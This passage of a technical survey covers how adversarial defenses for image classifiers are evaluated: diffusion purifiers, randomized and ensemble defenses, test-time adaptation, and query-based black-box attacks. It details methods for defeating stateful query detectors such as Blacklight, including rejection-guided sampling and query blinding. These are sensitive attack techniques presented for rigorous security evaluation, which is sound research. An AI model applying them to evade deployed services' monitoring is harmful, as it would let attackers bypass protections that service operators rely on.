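- Checkpointing keeps a few intermediate results and recomputes the others when the gradient needs them. It is exact but slow.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes an exact method whose memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

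Evaluating even a weak defense can take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real*, the evaluators attacked a diffusion purifier that used only nine steps. They first took gradients from a small image network, which left accuracy at 69%, higher than without the attack. They then ran 100 PGD steps on 64 correctly classified images, which took two days on two A100 GPUs. Worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1%, or 9 of the 64 images. The purifier's output varied so much between runs that it sometimes caused errors by itself, so the attack may not have caused the whole drop.

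### What the re-evaluations changed

Lee and Kim re-evaluated DiffPure with 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same type of classifier throughout.

| Measured by | Attack | Gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | Substitute | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint | 74.38% |
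| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Surrogate | 46.84% |

Replacing the adjoint gradient with a surrogate lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points, and replacing AutoAttack with PGD, with the gradient held fixed, lowered accuracy by another 16.8 points. AutoAttack may have been weaker because, on a random defense, Auto-PGD's step-size rule can count a lucky draw as progress.

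The surrogate is an approximation, so an exact gradient might lower accuracy by more than the 27.5 points.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers purifiers that clean web pages before an AI agent reads them. Its attack already uses exact gradients for the denoising, which helps isolate the effect of more attack steps. For two purifiers, the evaluators continued the attack to 180 steps with a smaller step size and added a restart. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for one and 15 for the other, but they used only 20 pages, and the interval for the larger drop runs from 2.5 to 30 points. Scoring the finished attacks again on 32 new random draws moved the results by at most 2.6 points, which suggests that the attacks hadn't overfitted to particular draws. Neither this check nor the work of Lee and Kim, who fixed the number of draws at 20, shows how much accuracy would fall if the attack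 itself averaged over more draws.

The same evaluators also raised the perturbation budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn any page plain grey, and accuracy was still 30% with one purifier and 35% with the other. Unless the agent could reach those accuracies by guessing, the attack was still failing to find some adversarial examples.

BPDA was the usual white-box test for purifiers before DiffPure. The next table compares BPDA with the strongest attack Lee and Kim ran using the purifier's gradients, either directly or through a surrogate. All the purifiers use diffusion or a closely related method except DISCO, which predicts clean colour values with a separate network.

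| Purifier | BPDA | Purifier's own gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

GDMP shows how a weak test can make a harmful design choice look like an improvement. It steers the denoising so that the cleaned image stays similar to the input. One form of this steering raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% and barely changed accuracy under BPDA, but it cut accuracy under the stronger attack from 38.44% to 6.88%. Presumably the steering restores the perturbation along with the image detail.

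Evaluation practice is still uneven. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws as its main test. It notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but still uses it to compare purifiers with adversarial training, which favors the purifiers. *NADD* (2026) acknowledges that adjoint gradients are inexact and uses them where exact ones can't be computed. *PurSAMERE* (2026) removes randomness by fixing the seed and giving it to the attacker, but its white-box attack relies on BPDA. Running that attack for 200 steps instead of 20 makes it more thorough but doesn't correct its gradient direction. Habibi and colleagues compare their oscillator network with DiffPure's 71.29% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, although Lee and Kim had measured 46.84% with a smaller classifier and 51.13% with a larger one.

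### Comparison with adversarial training

Purifiers are still far more accurate under these attacks than undefended networks, whose accuracy is about zero. A fair comparison with adversarial training uses the lowest accuracy measured for each defense. The table makes this comparison on CIFAR-10 with classifiers of the same size, using Lee and Kim's results for PGD and AutoAttack.

| Defense | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 |
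|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 63.38% | 78.80% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 79.45% |
| Lee and Kim's own purifier | 55.82% | 83.59% |

Adversarial training is clearly more robust under l∞. Purifiers do better under l2, although Lee and Kim, who compared results under PGD alone, concluded that adversarial training was better under both. Relying on the purifiers' lead would be risky because their figures come from approximate gradients and could fall, whereas AutoAttack's estimates are close to accurate for plain adversarially trained networks. Lee and Kim's purifier cleans each image eight times, using 470 denoising steps in total, and averages ten such runs, so an attack with exact gradients would take a great deal of computation. With a larger classifier, this purifier's l2 lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.4.

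On ImageNet at 4/255, Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of 42.15% for their purifier, 38.71% for DiffPure and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained network they compared. They attacked the purifiers with only 20 PGD steps, a tenth of the number they used on CIFAR-10.

Nie and colleagues had reported that purifying images before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier raised accuracy under attack, but Lee and Kim found that it lowered accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% at DiffPure's noise level, and to 52.97% at twice that level. In their experiment, the attack and defense both used five denoising steps, so the attacker could differentiate through the actual defense.

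### Denoisers inside certified defenses

Denoisers can also be used in defenses with provable robustness. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. A theorem guarantees that no l2 change below a certain size can alter that label, whether or not an attacker can compute useful gradients. The theorem allows any processing of the noisy copies, so a designer can denoise each one and pass it to an ordinary classifier that wasn't trained on noisy images.

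DiffPure starts by adding Gaussian noise to the input, so a majority vote over many runs would carry the same kind of guarantee as randomized smoothing. At its CIFAR-10 noise level, if 99% of runs agreed on a label, the guarantee would cover l2 changes of up to about 0.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An l∞ budget of 8/255 allows l2 changes of up to 1.74, more than four times as large.

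## Randomized, ensemble and test-time adaptive defenses

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to prove a robustness guarantee. Most other randomized defenses have no such proof. They rely on the attacker not knowing which random choices the defense will make for the next image, even if the attacker knows how it makes them. A perturbation therefore has to work for choices the attacker hasn't seen.

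### Expectation over Transformation

Suppose a defense resizes each image at random before classifying it. For one pixel, the gradient of the loss is +5 in 30% of the draws and −1 in the other 70%. The attacker should raise the pixel, because this increases the loss by 0.8 per unit on average (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1). But a PGD attack that takes the sign of the gradient from a single draw lowers the pixel 70% of the time, and running it for longer doesn't help. If the attack averages the gradients from ten draws before taking the sign, it raises the pixel 85% of the time, and more draws bring this close to 100%.

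This averaging is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The attacker wants to raise the expected loss over the defense's random transformations t. If transformation t occurs with probability p_t, the expected loss is the sum of p_t · L(f(t(x)), y) over all t. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the p_t don't depend on x, so

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x)), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)), y).$$

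At every step, the attacker draws m new transformations and averages their gradients.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used EOT on two defenses that add randomness in different places. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in every layer, with a probability that depends on how strongly each neuron responds. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a division by near-zero numbers cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. The equation above holds only approximately for this defense because the probabilities change with the image, but the approximation was good enough for the attack.

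Random resizing and padding enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 versions of each image. The designers tested the defense with perturbations optimized against a small, fixed set of versions, and called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". The network kept 32.8% accuracy on the ImageNet images it had originally classified correctly, but the perturbations had overfitted to the fixed set. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) samples new versions at every step, so it doesn't need to go through them all, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

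Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran several of these attacks with only one draw per step, usually with smaller steps. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defense | With EOT (steps × draws) | Without EOT (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 100% (1,000 × 30) | 100% (200) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 100% (500 × 10) | 100% (500) |
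| Random input transformations (Guo) | 100% (1,000 × 30) | 99.0% (1,000) |
| Detector that adds random noise | 100% (100 × 40) | 96.1% (4,000) |

The attack that the designers of random resizing thought impossible needed only 200 gradients per image. Gao and colleagues explain that an attack with many small steps already averages over the random draws. This should work when most draws give a similar gradient direction. They did not for the pixel in the example, so evaluators still need EOT for defenses with more randomness. BaRT, introduced in 2019, applies a random subset of 25 transformations in random order, and researchers took three years to break it. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) points out that BaRT's designers attacked it with approximate gradients, which can be misleading.

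### Scoring a classifier that changes its mind

A randomized defense can label the same image differently on different runs, so the evaluator needs a rule for when an attack has succeeded. The table gives the attacker's probability of success under four rules, assuming each run independently mislabels the altered image with probability 0.3 or 0.7.

| Rule | 0.3 per run | 0.7 per run |
|---|---|---|
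| A single run is wrong | 30% | 70% |
| At least one of ten runs is wrong | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Most of eleven runs are wrong | 8% | 92% |
| All ten of ten runs are wrong | under 0.001% | 3% |

The right rule for counting an attack as successful depends on the threat model. If each run independently misclassifies an image with probability 0.3, an attacker who can resubmit the image and needs only one error succeeds within ten tries with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. The single-run rule suits an attacker with one chance. The majority rule is fair only if the deployed system takes a vote over eleven runs for every image.

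Voting over several runs also lowers accuracy when a single run is more likely to be wrong than right. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) describes a network that adds noise inside its layers. Under weak attacks, voting over 50 runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than a single run, but under strong attacks it was less accurate.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes defining a randomized classifier as the average of its logits over all random draws. This average gives each input a fixed label, so robust accuracy is well defined. In practice, evaluators estimate the average from a finite number of runs, and should use enough runs for a reliable estimate before counting an attack as a success. They have typically used 10 to 30 runs.

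Athalye and colleagues used the last rule in the table, which favours the defense most. Even under this rule, random resizing had 0.0% accuracy and activation pruning had less than 10%. An evaluator trying to show that a defense is broken should use a rule like this one, but a designer claiming robustness should let the attacker retry.

### What random preprocessing costs

If a network gives the same answer for every random version of an image, the randomness has no effect and the attacker can ignore it. But designers train networks on randomly transformed images to make the networks' answers more consistent, because otherwise accuracy on clean images falls.

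Gao and colleagues show this trade-off in a small model where each input is a single number. Inputs with label +1 are centered on +1 and inputs with label −1 on −1, both with standard deviation 1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the input. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 to the input. The table uses their formulas for the case where the random number has standard deviation 1 and an attacker can move the input by 0.5.

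| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random defense, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random defense, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many runs | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defense helps at first but the benefit disappears as the classifier recovers its accuracy. The last column counts all inputs, and there the defense never helps, because it loses more correct answers than it protects. The model is very simple, but Gao and colleagues also found that robustness on photographs fell when they trained networks further on the defense's output. Their conference slides add that random defenses still make black-box attacks harder, which is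 separate from white-box robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded that randomness rarely helps a defense unless there is a principled reason to include it.

### Ensembles of weak defenses

An ensemble combines several networks or defenses in the hope that no single perturbation fools them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether combining weak defenses produces a strong one.

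One of their three cases was feature squeezing, which runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. It rejects the image if the probabilities differ too much between any two versions. The two copies were meant to complement each other, since rounding colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The designers reported 99.74% accuracy at telling adversarial images from clean ones against two static attacks.

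He and colleagues first attacked each part alone. For the rounding, they checked after every optimization step whether the rounded version of the current image was misclassified, and repeated the search from random starting points. The table shows the average l2 change they needed.

| Defense | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels (2 for digits, 8 for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
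| Median smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |

Smoothing gave no protection, so it added little to the combination. He et al. then searched for images that the classifier gave the same wrong label with and without squeezing, and these also got past the combined detector. They also combined three detectors that other researchers had proposed separately, and fooling all three took barely more change to the image than fooling the strongest one.

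He et al. suggest that combining defenses helps little because adversarial examples transfer, so one that fools one component often fools the others too. They tested only 100 images from each dataset, but later work supports their finding. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reaches the same conclusion about an ensemble based on different image transformations, and *CARE* (2024) about simple ensembles in security applications. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) agree that most ensembles remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, though they found that networks combined through an error-correcting code did better than ordinary ensembles.

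### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined randomness with an ensemble inside a single network. The defense turns each image into a stack of copies at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, and applies random noise, shifts and colour changes to them. A small classifier attached to each of many layers makes a separate prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, predictions from its inner layers are often still "dog".

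The defense combines the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax. Suppose three layers give these logits for "cat" and "dog", and an attacker has fooled only the third.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat, after subtracting the layer's maximum | Dog, after subtracting the layer's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | −16 | 0 |

A plain average gives 5 for cat and 8.3 for dog, so the one fooled layer changes the answer to "dog". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit. It then subtracts each label's highest remaining score across layers, which is zero for both labels here. Finally, it takes a middle-ranking score for each label, such as the second highest. That gives 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the answer stays "cat".

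With this defense, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training or extra data. Light adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%, above the best results of the time. They also showed that attacks on the network changed images in ways people could interpret. For example, optimizing a blank image for a label produced a recognizable picture of that class. They hypothesized that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful will also be robust.

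Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its official code because the larger models behind the highest figures weren't public. They first ran the planted-example test, in which the evaluator modifies the network so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist. The original attack found the planted example only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss and saw sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random choices.

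CrossMax caused most of the remaining difficulty. Its output for each label depends on one layer's score, and that layer can change with every small step. So Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average during the attack, then tested the resulting images on the real defense. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
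|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

With a sample of 100 images, the uncertainty is several percentage points, which is small compared with the drop. Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that the network had misclassified on its first run, because a randomized network might classify them correctly on the next.

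An earlier version of the paper reported accuracy close to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced this result to a bug in the attack, which ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output. The total change could therefore reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, corrected the attack, and began saving the finished images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

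Fort reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defense under his own correctly bounded attack. He also argued that some of the successful attacks had changed what the image showed. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of labels, and most people chose "road" for an image of a house and "mountain" for an image of the sea. This is weak evidence, because he used only two images and offered only a few labels. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations looked meaningful and others didn't. If changes of 8/255 often altered the true label, the leading adversarially trained networks could hardly keep over 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so ambiguous images are unlikely to explain a fall to 11%.

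### Defenses that adapt at test time

An adaptive test-time defense runs an optimization for each new input and changes either the input or the network before making a prediction. Diffusion purifiers belong to this group. "Adaptive" has a different meaning in "adaptive attack". RobustBench excludes adaptive test-time defenses, so they rarely undergo standard testing.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine such defenses and compared each with its base model, the same network without the adaptation. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except for the closed-loop defense, which they tested at 2/255.

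| What the defense does at test time | Reported | Re-tested | Base model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a stable neural ODE | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Moves the image away from all labels at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Moves the image to raise confidence in its current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Moves the image until a detector rates it as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
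| Restores agreement between altered copies of the image | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Corrects the network's inner activations (closed-loop) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Moves the image until two altered copies get similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step towards images that a discriminator rates as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

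The first five base models were already robust. With adaptation, four became slightly less robust and one stayed the same. The other four became more robust, but three of them gained less than 6 points, and the denoising defense reached only 33.7%, well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. Losses of one or two points are best read as no gain. On two other networks, the defense in the second row matched its base model to within 0.2 points.

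The third defense raises the network's confidence in the label the network already favours, so the defense almost never changes the answer. The higher confidence flattens the loss, which hampers attacks that use gradients or scores and can make the network look more robust than it is. An attack that uses only the final label left both the defense and its base model at 66.6% accuracy, and adversarial examples made on the base model reduced both to 63.7%.

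### Attacking through the adaptation

The network classifies the adjusted image, so the attacker's gradient has to pass through the adjustment, as it does through any preprocessing step. An attack that ignores the adjustment raises the loss at the unadjusted image, and the defense may then undo the attack's effect. An evaluator who can't differentiate through the adjustment can approximate or bypass it.

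- **Exact gradients.** The denoising defense is ADP, one of the purifiers that Lee and Kim later re-tested with almost the same result. Its designers had approximated its ten cleaning steps with the identity function, whereas Croce and colleagues differentiated through them and averaged over 200 random draws.
- **Approximate gradients.** The designers of the closed-loop defense thought an adaptive attack infeasible. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defense, which kept 34.5% accuracy against adversarial examples made on the base model. They then computed the gradient of the final pass only and treated the corrections as fixed, which cut accuracy to 9.5% with the same 20 PGD steps and to 5.6% with Auto-PGD.
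- **Gradients along the way.** For the slowest defense, they averaged the network's gradients at all the intermediate images that the adjustment produced. This pushes every stage towards an error, and accuracy fell to 3.7%.
- **Transfer from the base model.** If the adaptation changes little, an image that fools the base model by a wide margin will probably fool the defended one too. This worked best on the neural ODE.

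When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original. It fails on most images against a robust base model, so an evaluator who transfers its output to the defense is mostly testing clean images. The neural ODE defense had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack's transferred output, but 52.2% on images that maximized the loss, whether or not they fooled the base model.

Croce and colleagues suggest that slow inference could become an advantage if it added even more computation for the attacker than for the defender. But the defender must do the extra computation for every image, while the attacker does it only for the images worth attacking. The slowest defense needs 110 forward and backward passes to adjust one image. The attack on it ran 1,000 iterations, or about 110,000 passes per image, which an attacker can easily manage.

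## Defenses against attacks that only query the model

A company that runs its classifier behind a web service can keep the weights secret, log every query, charge for queries, alter the scores it returns and close accounts. An attacker who could run a million gradient steps on a private copy may not be able to afford a million paid queries, so a defense can be useful by making attacks expensive. Such services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023).

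### Finding a direction from outputs

Some services return a score for every label. Score-based attacks such as NES estimate the gradient from the scores of many noisy copies of an image. The attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All estimated the gradient in the same way. Square Attack also uses scores but does not estimate the gradient.

Other services return only the top label. Decision-based attacks then usually start from an image that already has the wrong label and work back towards the original. HopSkipJump repeats three steps:

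1. Search along the line between the current image and the original for the point where the label changes.
2. Query many slightly altered copies of that point. The average difference between the copies with the wrong label and the copies with the right one gives a direction that leads away from the boundary.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the label is still wrong, and return to step 1.

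Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, measured how many queries five attacks needed to force a randomly chosen label. The table gives medians.

| Attack | Attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO (discrete search) | Scores | 760 | 3,066 |
| NES | Scores | 1,961 | 10,213 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 957 | 12,625 |
| Boundary | Label | 2,076 | 69,509 |
| NES, label-only version | Label | 6,447 | Most unfinished at 100,000 |

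HopSkipJump and Boundary used an l2 budget and the others used an l∞ budget, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Causing any error at all takes far fewer queries. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack needs about 112 queries on average at an l∞ budget of 0.05.

### Noise and altered scores

Score-based attacks depend on small differences between the model's answers, which a little noise can hide. Suppose a change to the image lowers the loss by 0.01, and the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each answer. Comparing two answers then correctly shows which image has the lower loss only 56% of the time. Querying each image 100 times and averaging the answers raises this to 92%, but the attack then needs 100 times as many queries. The attacker can also compare images that are further apart, so that the difference in loss is larger relative to the noise.

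Other defenses change the scores more deliberately. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the logits by a random factor. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, reshapes the loss so that steps that help the attack appear to hurt it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that uses the model's gradients to choose misleading scores while keeping the top label the same.

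They tested these defenses on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The table shows their results for Square Attack at an l∞ budget of 0.05. The last column, calculated from their figures, includes the 1,000 queries used on each image where the attack failed.

| Defense | Success rate | Queries per successful attack | Queries per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 112 | 119 |
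| Noise on the input | 80.5% | 179 | 421 |
| Noise on the logits | 64.1% | 114 | 674 |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 91 | 1,205 |
| AAA | 43.4% | 82 | 1,386 |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 11 | 2,267 |

The third column makes the strongest defense look like the cheapest to attack, because the attack still succeeds only on the easiest images. The last column better reflects the cost, at least for an attacker who can give up on one image and try another. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, gradient confusion raises the cost of an adversarial example from about 18 cents to $3.40. The cap on queries also matters, since few real attackers would stop after spending $1.50 on an image they cared about.

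### Averaging and reversing

Javeri and colleagues also ran adaptive versions of Square Attack against three of the defenses, using an ImageNet model. The version that averaged ten answers per image succeeded 36.2% of the time against random logit scaling, even though the 1,000-query cap limited it to at most 100 different images. They didn't try averaging against plain input or output noise, so they didn't measure how a larger query budget would affect those defenses.

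Averaging doesn't help against AAA and gradient confusion because they give the same answer every time, so repeated queries only use up the budget. Javeri and colleagues therefore also tried an attack that reverses direction when it stops making progress, and reported the better of the two adaptive attacks as the worst case. For gradient confusion, that was a 30.1% success rate. But ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded 33.8% of the time on the same model under l∞, so if the adaptive tests also used l∞, the worst case should be at least 33.8%.

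Reversing direction works well against AAA. The first version of AAA maps the true loss L, here the gap between the top two scores, to

$$D(L) = 2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L .$$

With τ = 4, a true gap of 7 appears as 5 and a true gap of 5 appears as 7, so an attacker who tries to shrink the gap rejects the better image. An attacker who knows this can try to increase the reported gap instead. A later version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches so that neither strategy works throughout. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, got past it by alternating between minimizing and maximizing the reported gap, switching each time the attack stalled. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% on ImageNet.

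Their replacement breaks the curve into many short pieces, some rising and some falling. With their example settings, true gaps of 3, 2 and 1 appear as 4.5, 1.8 and 3.1, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in. They report that it holds up better than AAA even under adaptive attacks.

All of these score-changing defenses except the noise leave the top label unchanged, so the model stays accurate for ordinary users. These label-preserving defenses therefore have no effect on attacks that use only the label, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge about their own defense. An attacker can switch to a label-only attack, so the defenses can't force an attacker to make more queries than that attack needs. Javeri and colleagues tested only score-based attacks, so their results don't show how many queries that is.

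### Looking for similar queries

Query attacks send long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019) proposed keeping a history of each account's queries. A small network converts every image to 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images are close together even after a slight rotation or shift. The defense computes the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in the history. If this average falls below a threshold, the defense closes the account and clears the history. Chen et al. set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger it if sent in random order.

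They measured the defense by the number of accounts an attacker would use up. The label-only NES attack always succeeded, but needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate possible because the defense needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

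Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defense with "query blinding", which alters each query enough to look different but not enough to change the model's answer. The best version, which trained a network to make the alterations, succeeded 76% of the time and cut detections to 97.

They calculated that if the defense stores queries for 100 hours, an attacker with one account who waits out every detection needs more than a year. If it stores only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send irrelevant images to push earlier queries out of the history. This attack costs about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with $20 without the defense.

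### Blacklight

Closing accounts does little if an attacker can open new ones cheaply and carry on from the same image. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight, which appeared at a security conference in 2022, to compare every query with those from all accounts and to reject matches. That requires a very fast comparison:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes mostly disappear.
2. Write the image as one long row of values, slide a window of 20 values along it, and compute a hash (a scrambled code that can't be reversed) for each position. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 hashes. A secret random value goes into each hash, so the attacker can't compute them.
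3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if it shares more than 25 of the 50 with any stored fingerprint.

Blacklight detected every attempt by the five attacks in the first table, usually within seven queries, with false positives below 0.1%. On CIFAR-10 it flagged more than 96% of queries for every attack except Boundary (68.8%). No attacker succeeded within 100,000 queries when Blacklight rejected everything it flagged. An attacker who waited for the daily reset of the stored fingerprints after each rejection would have needed about three years.

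The tests with added noise and rotated images were less informative. Li and colleagues report that Blacklight detected every successful attack, but they count an attack as detected if Blacklight flags any one of its queries. An attacker who ignores rejections cares about how many queries get through.

### Using rejections as information

An attacker can infer from a rejection that a query was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this information in a general method called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which can be applied to attacks that estimate gradients with random noise.

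1. Choose a noise level halfway between a lower and an upper limit, and send about 20 noisy copies of the image.
2. If the service rejects too many of them, search the higher noise levels. Otherwise search the lower ones.
3. After about ten rounds, use the smallest noise level that gets through, and estimate the gradient with it.
4. Replace any query that the service still rejects with a new random one.

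The same search sets the attack's step size and how precisely it locates the boundary. Larger noise gives a coarser gradient estimate, but the attack only needs a direction that is right on average. The attacker doesn't need to know which defense is running, or whether there is one.

Feng and colleagues modified six attacks in this way and tested them on four defenses. The table gives success rates against Blacklight on 100 images, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The six unmodified attacks all had a 0% success rate on both datasets.

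| Attack | Attacker sees | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES (chosen label) | Scores | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square (any error) | Scores | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump (chosen label) | Label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA (chosen label) | Label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree (any error) | Label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary (any error) | Label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

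NES needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Blacklight added roughly 600 more, which cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost Feng and colleagues found was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. PIHA, which uses a different kind of image fingerprint, and a detector for malware on industrial devices did no better. At least one attack had a success rate of 99% or more against each of them on every dataset.

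The 2019 defense bans accounts, so the attacker would lose an account with every rejection during the search. Feng and colleagues found that running the ordinary attacks and switching accounts took fewer accounts. Square Attack needed two accounts, SurFree three, and the other four attacks between 14 and 21 each. An attack that finishes in 146 queries can trigger only a few detections if each takes about 50 queries.

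They also tried to repair Blacklight. Loosening its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 raised false positives from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but then a user who sent the same unaltered image twice might get two different answers, giving an attacker an error without any change to the image.

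### What a cost claim should include

An estimate of the time and money an attack requires depends on the attacks available when the estimate is made. By the reasoning of Chen and colleagues, an attack that triggers three detections instead of 97 would take under two weeks of waiting, or about $45 in queries. This comparison somewhat favors the newer attack, SurFree, which only has to cause an error, while Chen and colleagues' attack had to reach a chosen label. A useful estimate includes the attack, its goal, the perturbation budget, the number of accounts, and the queries per success, counting those spent on failed attempts.

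It should also give the rate of false alarms on realistic traffic. At 0.2%, a service with a million legitimate queries a day would reject about 2,000 of them. The published rates come from collections of mostly unrelated photographs, whereas real users retry failed uploads, send several shots of the same scene or submit frames from a video. Blacklight rejects exact repeats, and because it compares queries across all accounts, it would also reject a popular image when a second person submits it. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of these defenses, so tuning can't remove all of the trade-off between catching attacks and rejecting ordinary users.

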